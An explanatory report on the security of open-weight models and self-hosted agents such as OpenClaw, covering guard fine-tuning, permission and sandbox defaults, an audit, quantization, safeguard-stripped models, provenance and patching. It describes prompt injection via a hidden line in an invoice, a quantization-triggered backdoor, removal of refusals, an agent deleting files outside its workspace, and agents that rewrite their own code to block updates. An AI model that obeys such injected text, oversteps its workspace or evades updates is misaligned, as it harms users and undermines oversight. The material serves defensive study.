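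A guard model's "safe" or "unsafe" label has no effect by itself. The surrounding software has to send every message to the guard, read the label correctly and block messages labeled unsafe. It also needs a rule for guard output that is neither label. If that output is garbled, a program that looks only for the word "unsafe" would let the message through, while one that requires the word "safe" would block it.

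Owners may want to adapt a guard to their own work. If the clinic's guard keeps flagging consultation notes that mention overdoses, for example, fine-tuning it on medical text looks like a sensible fix.

### What harmless fine-tuning did to three guards

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026; not the TamperBench team) tested the effect of such fine-tuning on three open guard models: IBM's Granite Guardian (2 billion weights), Meta's LlamaGuard-3 (8 billion) and WildGuard (built on a Mistral model with 7 billion). They fine-tuned each guard with LoRA on 2,000 harmless examples from a general instruction dataset, in fewer than 200 weight updates. They then sent each guard 20 harmful prompts and counted the refusals with a keyword search.

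They also looked inside the models. A guard that can distinguish harmful text from harmless text should represent the two differently, and the team measured the gap like this:

separation = |μ_harmful − μ_harmless| / (σ_harmful + σ_harmless)

Here μ is the average internal representation of each kind of prompt, and σ is how widely the prompts scatter around that average. A score of 0 means the two averages coincide. The table's last column shows a modified form of fine-tuning that the team designed to preserve the gap between them.

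| Guard and measure | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | After modified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| Granite Guardian, separation | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| WildGuard, refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| WildGuard, separation | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| LlamaGuard-3, refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3, separation | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Granite Guardian neither refused nor complied with any of the 20 prompts, and its replies were incoherent. Hossain and colleagues suggest that it had concentrated its knowledge of harm in a few internal directions, which made it efficient but easy to damage. Three models are too few to test that idea. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because they mean that harmful and harmless prompts had become indistinguishable on average, which a numerical fault in the training run could also produce. Whatever the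 cause, testing the guard on a handful of known harmful messages would have revealed that it no longer worked.

The other two results are harder to interpret. With 20 prompts, each counts for 5 percentage points, so WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. Guards are also meant to label messages rather than refuse them. The original LlamaGuard-3 neither refused nor complied on 18 of the 20 prompts, probably because it replies with a label, which the keyword search would not have counted. Its refusals rose after fine-tuning even though its internal separation weakened. These percentages therefore don't measure how many harmful messages a guard would wrongly pass.

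A second test gives firmer evidence of damage to WildGuard. On prompts from four public collections, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the modified version. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share on all four collections, from 14% to 27% on the worst of them. These figures depend on the accuracy of LlamaGuard-3, another guard model, which was used as the judge. WildGuard's results also undermine the paper's claim that internal separation is a good warning sign, because its separation score rose slightly while its behaviour got worse. A different internal measure, the plain distance between the two averages, fell from 11.03 to 7.94.

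The modified training adds a second term to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ · penalty

Before training, the team ran 80 prompts, half of them harmful, through the original guard and recorded the internal directions that best distinguished the two halves. During training, the penalty rises when the guard's response to those prompts shifts along these directions, and shifts along the strongest directions count most. The penalty's weight, λ, automatically moves towards 1.5 times its current value when the new task pushes the guard in the direction opposite to the penalty, and towards half its current value when both push in the same direction.

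This remedy is partial, and the owner has to apply it during fine-tuning, using a copy of the original guard for comparison. It protects only what the 80 prompts cover. They included just 38 distinct harmful prompts, and WildGuard's failure rate on prompts about physical harm rose from 0% to 10% with the remedy in place. The clinic could avoid these problems by leaving the guard's weights unchanged and having its software handle flagged notes differently, for example by sending them to a nurse for review.

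### Permissions and human approval

The agent software enforces permissions, so they don't depend on the model complying. If the rules allow email only to the accountant, a model misled by the hidden line in the invoice still can't send the customer list to the supplier. It could send the accountant the wrong total, though, because permissions restrict kinds of action without checking whether a particular use is sensible.

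Human approval restores that judgement, provided the agent then does exactly what the person approved. Suppose the owner approves a script that adds up invoices, but something rewrites it just before it runs. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, the software now checks that the script matches the reviewed version byte for byte. A lasting approval can also apply to one exact command in one folder. The developers acknowledge that an approved script can still load other code, which may have changed since the approval.

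An owner who sees fifty approval requests a day will probably stop reading them. Version 2.0 lets an owner give a recurring task a standing approval, see how often the task has used it, and withdraw it. The withdrawal takes effect the next time the task starts a command. Each session can also have one of four permission modes, from read-only to full access, and only administrators can grant full access.

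These controls apply only if the owner turns them on. By default, OpenClaw runs commands directly on the owner's computer without asking for approval, and its developers describe this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user.

### OpenClaw's trust boundary

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, connects the agent to chat apps, holds the settings and credentials, and controls which requests go ahead. The developers support one trust boundary per Gateway, meaning one owner or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent shares its powers. If the firm's owner lets a temporary worker message the invoice agent, that worker can ask it for anything the owner could, unless the owner sets limits. People who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate machines.

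The table combines the defaults from several pages of documentation, including OpenClaw's *Security* and OpenClaw's *Secrets management*.

| Control | Default | Mainly protects the owner from |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine | On, except in container images | Outsiders |
| Unknown senders get a pairing code instead of an answer | On for most chat apps | Outsiders |
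| Agent responds only in approved group chats | On for most chat apps | Outsiders |
| Agent asks before running a command | Off | The agent |
| Sandbox | Off | The agent |
| Credentials stay out of readable files | Off, with a separate choice for each credential | The agent |
| Agents can't read each other's sessions | Off for agents outside a sandbox | Colleagues and other agents |

OpenClaw's default settings therefore limit who can message the agent but place few restrictions on what the agent can do. They don't protect against malicious content in documents the owner has requested, such as a supplier's invoice, which the agent opens with all its permissions. In a paper on agents of this type, Li, Li and Li (2026) argue that hidden instructions, broad permissions and weak isolation make one another worse. OpenClaw's defaults leave permissions broad and isolation weak, so an agent that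 follows a hidden instruction can do whatever the owner's account can do.

The developers don't count this as a flaw in the software. They close a report without action if it shows only that hidden text can manipulate the model, and they fix the problem if the attack also gets past a rule, a login or a sandbox. This distinction works for people who maintain software, since no patch can make a model impossible to fool. But an owner whose installation is fully patched can still lose the customer list.

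### Passwords and keys

An agent that reads email and pays bills needs credentials, and OpenClaw still accepts them as plain text in its settings files. An agent that can open those files can read the credentials. Owners can replace each credential with a reference to a password manager or another protected source, but this helps only when no readable copy is left anywhere, including in old backups and copied settings.

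Version 2.0 added a local store with two kinds of entry. The agent's commands can read one kind directly. For the other kind, a command sends a web request without the password, and the Gateway adds the password on the way out if the owner has approved the destination. The model never sees that password, so it can't repeat it to a supplier.

The method works only for encrypted web requests from commands that run on the Gateway's machine. Commands in containers can't use it, so an owner who turns on OpenClaw's ordinary sandbox loses this protection for the commands inside. The store isn't encrypted on disk and relies on the computer's file permissions, so with the sandbox off, a command running under the same user account may well be able to read it.

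### Did version 2.0 ship with its sandbox off?

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register, describes a new sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default. OpenClaw's release notes confirm that direct execution without a sandbox remains the default. The sandbox is only partly new, because OpenClaw's online documentation in May 2026 already offered three settings: off, on for everything except the main chat, and on for everything. Version 2.0 added a designated place to prepare code from outside contributors and separate environments for guests whose sessions require a sandbox.

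OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* still listed sandboxing as off by default in late October 2026. The summary line of the October release notes, *v2026.10.1*, mentions add-on discovery and backups but no sandbox change.

OpenClaw's sandbox is strict once an owner turns it on. Its default container, as described in *The trust boundary*, has no network connection, a read-only system disk and no administrator rights. The software also blocks the container from accessing certain folders that hold credentials or system files, and the owner can't turn off this block. If an owner sets a command to run in the sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of running directly on the computer.

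Under the middle setting, the main chat still runs outside the sandbox, directly on the computer, and a sole owner would probably ask about invoices there. An administrator can also exempt a single chat from the sandbox, and the exemption survives restarts. But even an administrator can't exempt a session whose creator has a role that requires a sandbox.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), another AI-written summary, describes one user's experiment with a September release on a Mac mini, with the sandbox off by default. It reports that the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned workspace folder, but declined one request to create a file outside it. Without the sandbox, the workspace is the folder where the agent starts, and nothing about it blocks access to other folders, so whether the agent stayed inside depended largely on the model.

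In that experiment, OpenClaw's built-in security check flagged the missing sandbox as critical because the owner had combined a very small model with web access. But the project's main security page includes the line "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape," which refers to the controls that keep outsiders away from the Gateway. A new user could easily assume it also covers the agent.

### The Trail of Bits audit

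In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. AI models search the code. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review the findings before passing them to a project's maintainers, then help to write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the programme's first week.

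ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own post, reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw: 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed every finding that required action, both in version 2.0 and in a long-term support release for users who had stayed on the older version.

Four kinds of fault kept recurring, and all of them lie in the software around the model:

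- A permission got lost between steps. Suppose a colleague may only read files and asks the agent for a weekly report. The agent sets up a scheduled job, and the job runs with the agent's full rights because the restriction didn't travel with the request.
- The same thing had several internal names. If the owner blocks a tool under one name and the agent asks for it under another, a check that compares only names will let it through.
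- The software checked one thing and used another. It might approve a file inside the permitted folder, only for the path to point somewhere else by the time the file opens.
- Access outlived its revocation. An owner removes a guest, but a command that the guest started an hour earlier keeps running with the old rights.

The release notes for version 2.0 list many fixes of these types, such as making a block on a tool apply to all of its names and keeping scheduled scripts within their creator's permissions. They also describe a remaining case of the third fault, in which the software checks for redirected file paths before it opens a file, so a path could still change between the two steps.

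Revocation is also only partly solved. When an owner withdraws a guest's invitation, OpenClaw now cancels the guest's registered background commands and stops a container that nobody else has used. A shared container keeps running, and detached programs inside it may survive. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, adds that revoked access can briefly look available on screen until the Gateway rejects the action. This is a smaller problem because the guest still can't carry out the action.

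The lack of critical findings is good news about OpenClaw's code, but it reveals little about the safety of the default settings. Under OpenClaw's definition, an agent that deletes files because it followed instructions on a web page has not exposed a vulnerability. If the auditors used the same definition, they did not count the greatest risk in a typical installation. An audit also does not show how many flaws it missed. The fixes protect only users who install them, and OpenClaw has had recurrent problems with users not doing so.

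### Hermes Agent and NemoClaw

Hermes Agent is an open-source alternative from the American company Nous Research. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an owner can have Hermes run its commands, file work and Python code on a separate system, while the main Hermes program still handles the agent's tool requests. OpenClaw has a comparable option that runs coding work on a temporary cloud machine. That machine gets credentials that expire after ten minutes, sends its model requests through the Gateway and keeps no transcript of its own.

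The comparison comes from a competitor and is between Hermes and an optional OpenClaw setup that most home users presumably never configure. The competitor fairly concedes that in both designs, what the agent can reach depends on the tools, folders and network access the owner has allowed. The choice between the two programs may therefore matter less than how the owner configures either one.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in stricter defaults. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes a policy on files and network access that applies as soon as the sandbox exists. If the agent tries to contact a site the policy doesn't permit, the software blocks the request and asks the owner. The policy initially permits a fairly broad set of sites, including GitHub and Telegram. An agent that already has an account on one of them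 could still post the customer list there without the software asking the owner.

### Strict defaults or owner choice

OpenClaw's developers have a serious argument for leaving the choice to owners. People install an agent so that it can use their files and accounts. OpenClaw's default container has no network connection, so a script inside it couldn't download an invoice or upload the total. The owner would have to allow exceptions one by one, and someone who finds that tedious may turn off the whole sandbox for good. The computer also belongs to the owner, who is usually the first to suffer if the agent wrecks it.

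The developers also complain that outsiders mistake intended behaviour for flaws. Of 109 GitHub reports labelled critical, OpenClaw's developers closed 95 as invalid. Many of these objected that the agent runs commands or that a setting with a warning on it is dangerous. The developers were judging complaints about their own design, and they accepted the other 14 as real and published them. Still, judging by these numbers, when a headline calls a flaw in an agent critical, it is often describing a default that somebody dislikes.

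Those who favour strict defaults can reply that many owners accept whatever the installer sets up, and that a person who has just learned what an agent is can't weigh the risk of a hidden instruction in an invoice. Li and colleagues want developers to build in limits that stay explicit and open to inspection even when the agent receives malicious instructions. Organisations with expert staff already add such limits. OpenAI, for example, runs persistent agents of this kind with sandboxing, monitoring, automatic review of actions and separate identities for agents.

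The argument from ownership is weakest when other people bear the loss. The firm's customers didn't agree to let an agent handle their addresses, and the clinic's patients had no say in whether its agent runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw's developers already put caution ahead of the owner's convenience in one such case, because setup in version 2.0 stops before it would put an agent on a network without a login. A sandbox that is on by default and requests approval for each new site, as NemoClaw's does, would apply the same caution to the agent's own actions. Owners, including those who mean harm, could still turn it off.

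Even a stricter default would spread slowly. When OpenClaw introduced permission modes in August, existing sessions without one kept their old settings after the upgrade.

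## Copies, conversions and which model file a user runs

The model files a user runs may well differ from the ones the developer tested for safety. Suppose a clinic downloads a model whose name mentions a well-known family, 8 billion weights, "medical" and "4-bit". After the developer released the original, one person fine-tuned it on medical text, another merged the result with a different model, and a third quantized the merge and uploaded it under a new name. Any of them could have accidentally weakened the model's refusals. If the last uploader copied the developer's description, the clinic will still see the safety results for the original model.

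### From the developer's release to the clinic's computer

Many people get their models from intermediaries. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, an account that repackages other developers' models had the most downloads, with 16.4% of the total, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%.

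People often choose a repackaged copy because they have limited memory. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, studied 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face and concluded that limited memory and processing power push people towards quantized models.

A long chain of modification and redistribution makes it harder to find out who caused a problem. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many such stages, sometimes in different countries, and that any participant can introduce harmful behaviour.

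| Step | What can change in the model's safety behaviour | What the user can still learn from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's release | Nothing yet, so the developer's own tests apply | Developer, family, size and usually some test results |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals can weaken or strengthen, as the audit of public fine-tunes found | Usually the original model, sometimes the training data |
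| Merging | The new model may refuse more or less than its parents | Perhaps the parents and their proportions |
| Quantization | Refusals can drop sharply or hardly change, depending on the method | Usually the format and the number of bits |
| Re-upload | The uploader can alter the chat template, the default system prompt or the weights | The new account's name and whatever description the uploader supplies |
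| Local installation | The owner's software may apply a different template or fetch newer files | Often only the short name that the owner typed |

Uploaders often don't say how they changed a model or what data it was trained on. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models derived from 299 originals. Uploaders stated the type of change for only 17% of the derivatives, and 15.6% of releases came with information about the training data.

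### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. In the simplest version, each weight in the new model is an average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

merged weight = (1 − w) · a + w · b

Here a and b are the parents' weights, and w is the second parent's share. Suppose the first parent refuses harmful requests and someone has removed the second parent's refusals. With w at 0.5, each merged weight is halfway between the parents' weights, but the refusal rate may not be halfway between theirs. In the experiment that tracked drifting weights, Qwen3-8B's safety score barely changed over the first part of the drift and then collapsed. A merge could similarly keep nearly all of the first parent's refusals or very few.

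People merge models to combine their skills. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 547 merges on Hugging Face that involved models without safeguards. Some people made these merges to add an ability such as reasoning. The study did not test how often the merged models refused requests. A label that lists every model used in a merge at least lets a user check whether any of them had its refusals removed.

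### What quantization does to refusals

Rounding changes each weight only slightly, but a small change can matter when a model is almost equally likely to open with a refusal or an answer. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six small models with the same models at higher precision. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and had 1 to 7 billion weights each.

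Most of the versions used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers, at 2 to 8 bits per weight. The others used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that Kadadekar tested at 4 bits. AWQ gives extra protection to the weights that most affect the model's activations. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors.

Kadadekar looked for versions that seemed fine but had become less safe. The third column shows the number of versions whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while their quality score changed by no more than 2 points. The last column shows the largest change in refusals according to a judge model.

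| Format | Versions tested | Fewer refusals, stable quality | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1, plus a borderline case | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

GGUF versions with 5 or more bits refused almost as often as the originals, and all 16 passed the study's wider safety checks. Converting to 4-bit GGUF also had little effect on refusals, but one of the six versions failed the wider checks.

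AWQ and GPTQ gave very different results with the same number of bits. Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of the eleven versions, while quality held steady. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B after GPTQ conversion, even though its score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5. The clinic can therefore tell little about its model's refusals from the "4-bit" in the name unless the label also gives the method. A clinic that checked only whether the summaries still read well could easily have approved a model that had lost many of its refusals.

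The gap between the methods may be smaller than it looks. Kadadekar combined earlier GGUF results with newer tests of AWQ and GPTQ, so differences in the software that ran the models could have contributed. The 8-point improvement in answers also suggests that something else changed, because rounding discards information and would not normally improve answers that much. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. The 3-bit version in the third column lost 13.6 points on the study's main refusal measure, but the judge's scores changed by no more than 8.2 points for any 3-bit version.

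Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a warning sign of lost refusals. The internal direction associated with refusing stayed almost the same after conversion (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in models that refused far less. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this extra error did not distinguish the models that lost refusals from those that kept them. The wording of the refusals was a better indicator, because models that lost refusals tended to open their refusals in more varied ways.

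Other research confirms that quantization can weaken refusals, but the effect varies. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports safety losses with several methods. After AWQ conversion, Google's Gemma models gave fewer harmful answers than Llama models, which the paper attributes to Gemma's stronger safety before conversion. The AWQ tests also varied how randomly the models chose their words, so they measured refusals under pressure rather than in ordinary use. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier findings, including some where quantization unintentionally made a model refuse more and some where moderate 4-bit rounding preserved or improved its trustworthiness.

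A malicious uploader can exploit the conversion. Kadadekar cites a 2024 demonstration by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues that a model can behave well at full precision and harmfully once someone quantizes it. Testing the full-precision files would miss the problem, so the clinic has to test the version it will run.

### Names, revisions and checksums

Under semantic versioning, a convention for numbering software releases, each part of a version number such as 2.1.3 indicates how large a change is and whether it might break other programs. Hugging Face has no official equivalent for models. Ajibode and colleagues found 148 naming practices there, and 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Some of those changes may have been harmless, such as saving the same weights in another format, but users could not tell from the name or documentation.

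Version numbers in model names were not much more informative. Major versions had an average of 31 types of change, compared with 10 for minor versions. But when the researchers sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor versions. They suspect that uploaders often choose the numbers arbitrarily. A higher version number is therefore not evidence that a model refuses more reliably than the previous release.

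A model's name on Hugging Face normally leads to the newest files in its repository, the online folder that holds an upload and its history. If the uploader replaces the weights on Tuesday, a clinic that downloaded the model on Monday and one that downloads it on Wednesday will have different models with the same name. A tag such as "latest" can also move to new files.

The clinic can avoid this by pinning a revision. Each change to a repository gets its own identifier, and a download program can request the files from that point in the history. The clinic then gets the same files every time, for as long as the repository exists. But a pinned installation will miss any later corrections, and owners of agent programs face the same trade-off. Pinning also doesn't fix the version of the software that runs the model, so a software update could still change the chat template.

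A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's entire contents, so changing even one weight produces a different string. If the clinic records the checksum when it tests a model, it can later confirm that it is still running the same file. It can't use the developer's checksum to verify a quantized copy, because quantization changes the checksum whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. A matching checksum also doesn't show that a model is safe, because the file may already have been harmful when the checksum was recorded.

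An account's name is weaker evidence than either. According to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*, a security scan found fake accounts posing as companies such as Visa and SpaceX. People who mistakenly thought one model came from a genetic testing company downloaded it thousands of times, and it contained code that searched for cloud passwords. Hugging Face verifies the profiles of some large companies, but a volunteer who repackages models may be unverified.

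Even an honest uploader can pass on an altered file. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* describes a flaw in a file-conversion service that could have let an attacker hijack models during conversion.

### Copies with the safeguards removed

Some uploaders remove refusals on purpose and advertise the result. 10a Labs searched for such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The team used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 accounts already known for producing many of these models. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 then sorted each into one of five groups:

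- 3,471 original models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards
- 8,164 compressed copies, which repackaged such a model for easier use
- 547 merges
- 178 data sets for removing safeguards or training harmful behaviour
- 5,367 false matches

There were about 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Three accounts had uploaded 52% of the copies, while at least 1,055 accounts had produced the originals, most of them publishing just one. After a program that automates the removal appeared in late 2025, output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338.

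These repository counts don't show how many distinct models exist or how many people use them. Someone who uploads the same weights in three formats may add three to the total, and a copy that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgements or measure its accuracy. Collecting the full output of 15 prolific accounts may also have made production look more concentrated than it is. A search for words like "uncensored" also misses models whose uploaders don't advertise the change or don't know about it, so the clinic's accidentally weakened model would not have appeared in the study.

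The advertised label is also inexact, because removing a model's refusals does not always remove all of them. 10a Labs cites earlier research in which such modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Deleting an original model leaves its copies in place because they are in separate repositories, often under other people's accounts. Other users made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals, and Hugging Face would still host those copies if it deleted every original. Some copies are also on other sites. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. The instructions for 43% of these applications mention a model registry other than Hugging Face, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

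Removing a large repackager should have more effect than removing a single producer. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The account had uploaded 936 of the compressed copies, or 11%. 10a Labs states that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Other accounts had probably already repackaged the popular models, and anyone who still has an original can quantize it again.

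### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's rules concern the purpose of an upload. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party copy of the policy, the company restricts content designed to damage or gain unauthorized access to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests could write such code, but its maker may not have designed it for that purpose.

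*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article on the news site Transformer, examines how the company applies this policy. It reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the company took down a modified version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive cyberattacks. Other models with similar marketing stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

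The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Its name did not mention cyberattacks. If Hugging Face judges models mainly by how uploaders describe them, an uploader may be able to satisfy the policy by changing the description but not the weights.

In an earlier article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's head of communications said more generally that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets others see the complaint, but it could also prompt users to save a copy before the company acts.

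404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users of another model-sharing site organised to download its image models of real people and upload them again to Hugging Face after the site announced a ban on such models. The site had given the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models, which also gave everyone else time to copy them.

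People disagree about whether a host should remove every model without safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter models themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering altered models to everyone is a different matter. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards replied that removing them only makes a model answer questions, and doesn't mean its user has bad intentions. Both points are reasonable, but the potential harm grows with the model's abilities. In tests by Anthropic in September, GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

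Responsibility for the policy is also passing to a new owner. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, which has 3 million models, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that developers would remain free to choose their models and would not have to use Nvidia's hardware. His promise is about openness and does not make clear how the platform will treat models without safeguards.

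### Signatures, watermarks and ancestry

Technical evidence can sometimes identify a model whose label is missing or false. Casper and colleagues list model provenance, the tracing of where a model came from, among the areas that still need research.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The developer computes the file's checksum and signs it with a secret key. The clinic computes the checksum again and uses the developer's public key to verify the signature. Verification fails if anyone has changed the file since the developer signed it, so it fails for every fine-tuned, merged or quantized copy, including harmless ones. Each person in the chain could sign their own version and name the signed file they started from, but the chain breaks if one of them doesn't. A signature can't show that the signer told the truth about the model or tested it.

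A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds so that others can recognise the model or its output. One kind uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two equal groups and makes the model slightly prefer one of them. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 from the preferred group, give or take 7. The chance that it contains 130 or more is less than one in 10,000. Software usually applies this preference as the model writes, so someone who self-hosts the model can leave out that step.

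A developer can instead train the pattern into the weights, for example by teaching the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. An investigator who gets those answers from an unlabelled model has good evidence of where it came from. But later fine-tuning may erase the pattern, and the clinic can't check for it without knowing the questions. If the developer publishes the questions, anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can train the model to answer differently.

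Ancestry inference needs no preparation by the developer, because it compares the weights of two models directly:

similarity = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (|θ₁| |θ₂|)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding weights of the two models. Models trained separately from random starting points usually score near 0, while a lightly fine-tuned or quantized copy stays close to 1. The clinic could use this score to check whether its "medical" model comes from the model family in its name.

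Comparing weights gives a less clear result after long retraining or a merge of several parent models. It also fails when someone trains a new model on an old one's answers, because the new model can learn the old one's behaviour without sharing its weights. Even a correct match identifies only the ancestor. Removing refusals can take a very small change to the weights, so two derivatives may be almost equally similar to the original although only one still refuses harmful requests.

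## Software releases, patches and unpatched agents

A clinic can keep the same model file for years, but agent software goes out of date faster. Researchers keep finding flaws in it, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to attack unpatched copies. An old installation of OpenClaw therefore becomes more dangerous even if nothing on the computer changes.

### From a flaw to a protected owner

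Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the agent that handles the small firm's invoices. The firm is safe from it only after seven steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the developers.
2. The developers write a fix.
3. They publish a release that contains it.
4. A notice tells owners which versions have the flaw.
5. The owner installs the release.
6. The agent restarts, because a running program keeps using its old code.
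7. The owner's settings keep the repaired control switched on.

A company that hosts its own product can carry out all of these steps itself, but with a self-hosted agent, the last three depend on the agent's owner.

Vendors often take months to fix a reported flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fixed release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The Chrome browser's developers were faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outsiders.

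Maintainers often don't fix problems that are reported in bulk. By November 2026, they had fixed 506 (24%) of the 2,118 problems reported by Patch the Planet, the programme behind OpenClaw's audit. OpenClaw did unusually well in fixing every audit finding that required action.

Once the developers of an open-source program publish a fix, anyone can read it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that this can reveal the flaw before all users have heard of the fix or installed it. But if the developers don't announce the fix, users have no reason to install it quickly. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) describes a flaw that developers fixed in May 2023 without an announcement. Most users did not install the fix promptly, and the flaw had no public identifier until 2024.

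Advisories now come sooner after fixes, at least for packages that run on Node.js, as OpenClaw does. *X.js* (2026) found that the median advisory came 162 days after the fix in the years up to 2018 and 64 days after it in 2021. Recent advisories usually come within days of the fix.

Attackers can also exploit flaws quickly. Among flaws that were listed as under attack within 90 days of their public record, *SoK* found a median delay of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. This excludes flaws that attackers took longer to exploit or never used, so it describes urgent cases, not typical ones. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports one urgent case in which attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours. Checking for updates once a month is too slow to protect against such attacks.

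### Installing the fix and keeping it on

OpenClaw's auto-updater is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, the updater also needs the Gateway to run as a managed service, which the computer can stop and restart on its own. If the firm's owner started the Gateway by typing a command in a terminal, the program can show that a new version is available but can't replace itself. The owner has to stop it, update it and start it again. Turning off update checks also stops automatic updates, though OpenClaw keeps the saved preference for them.

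Some owners run OpenClaw from its source code. According to *Updating*, a copy of the project's early 2026 documentation, the installer fetches new code for these installations only if the local code is unmodified. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that agents of this type can rewrite their own code. An agent that has done so might block its own updates, and its code may no longer match any version named in a security notice.

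Settings can undo a fix after the owner has installed it, so a release with a better login won't protect an installation whose owner has set it up to skip the login. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security company Bitsight, Cruz describes owners who wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, which OpenClaw's checks made difficult. Some switched off the check that identifies each device. Others put a second program in front of the Gateway, which made visitors from the internet look like the owner using the computer directly.

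### OpenClaw's fixes in 2026

OpenClaw version 2026.1.29, released on January 29, fixed three serious flaws. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that code for exploiting them was public. The best known let an outsider steal the owner's login token, a stored key to the Gateway, if the owner clicked a malicious link. Public disclosure followed on February 3, which gave owners five days to update first. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that installations closed to outside connections were also at risk, because the owner's browser made the connection.

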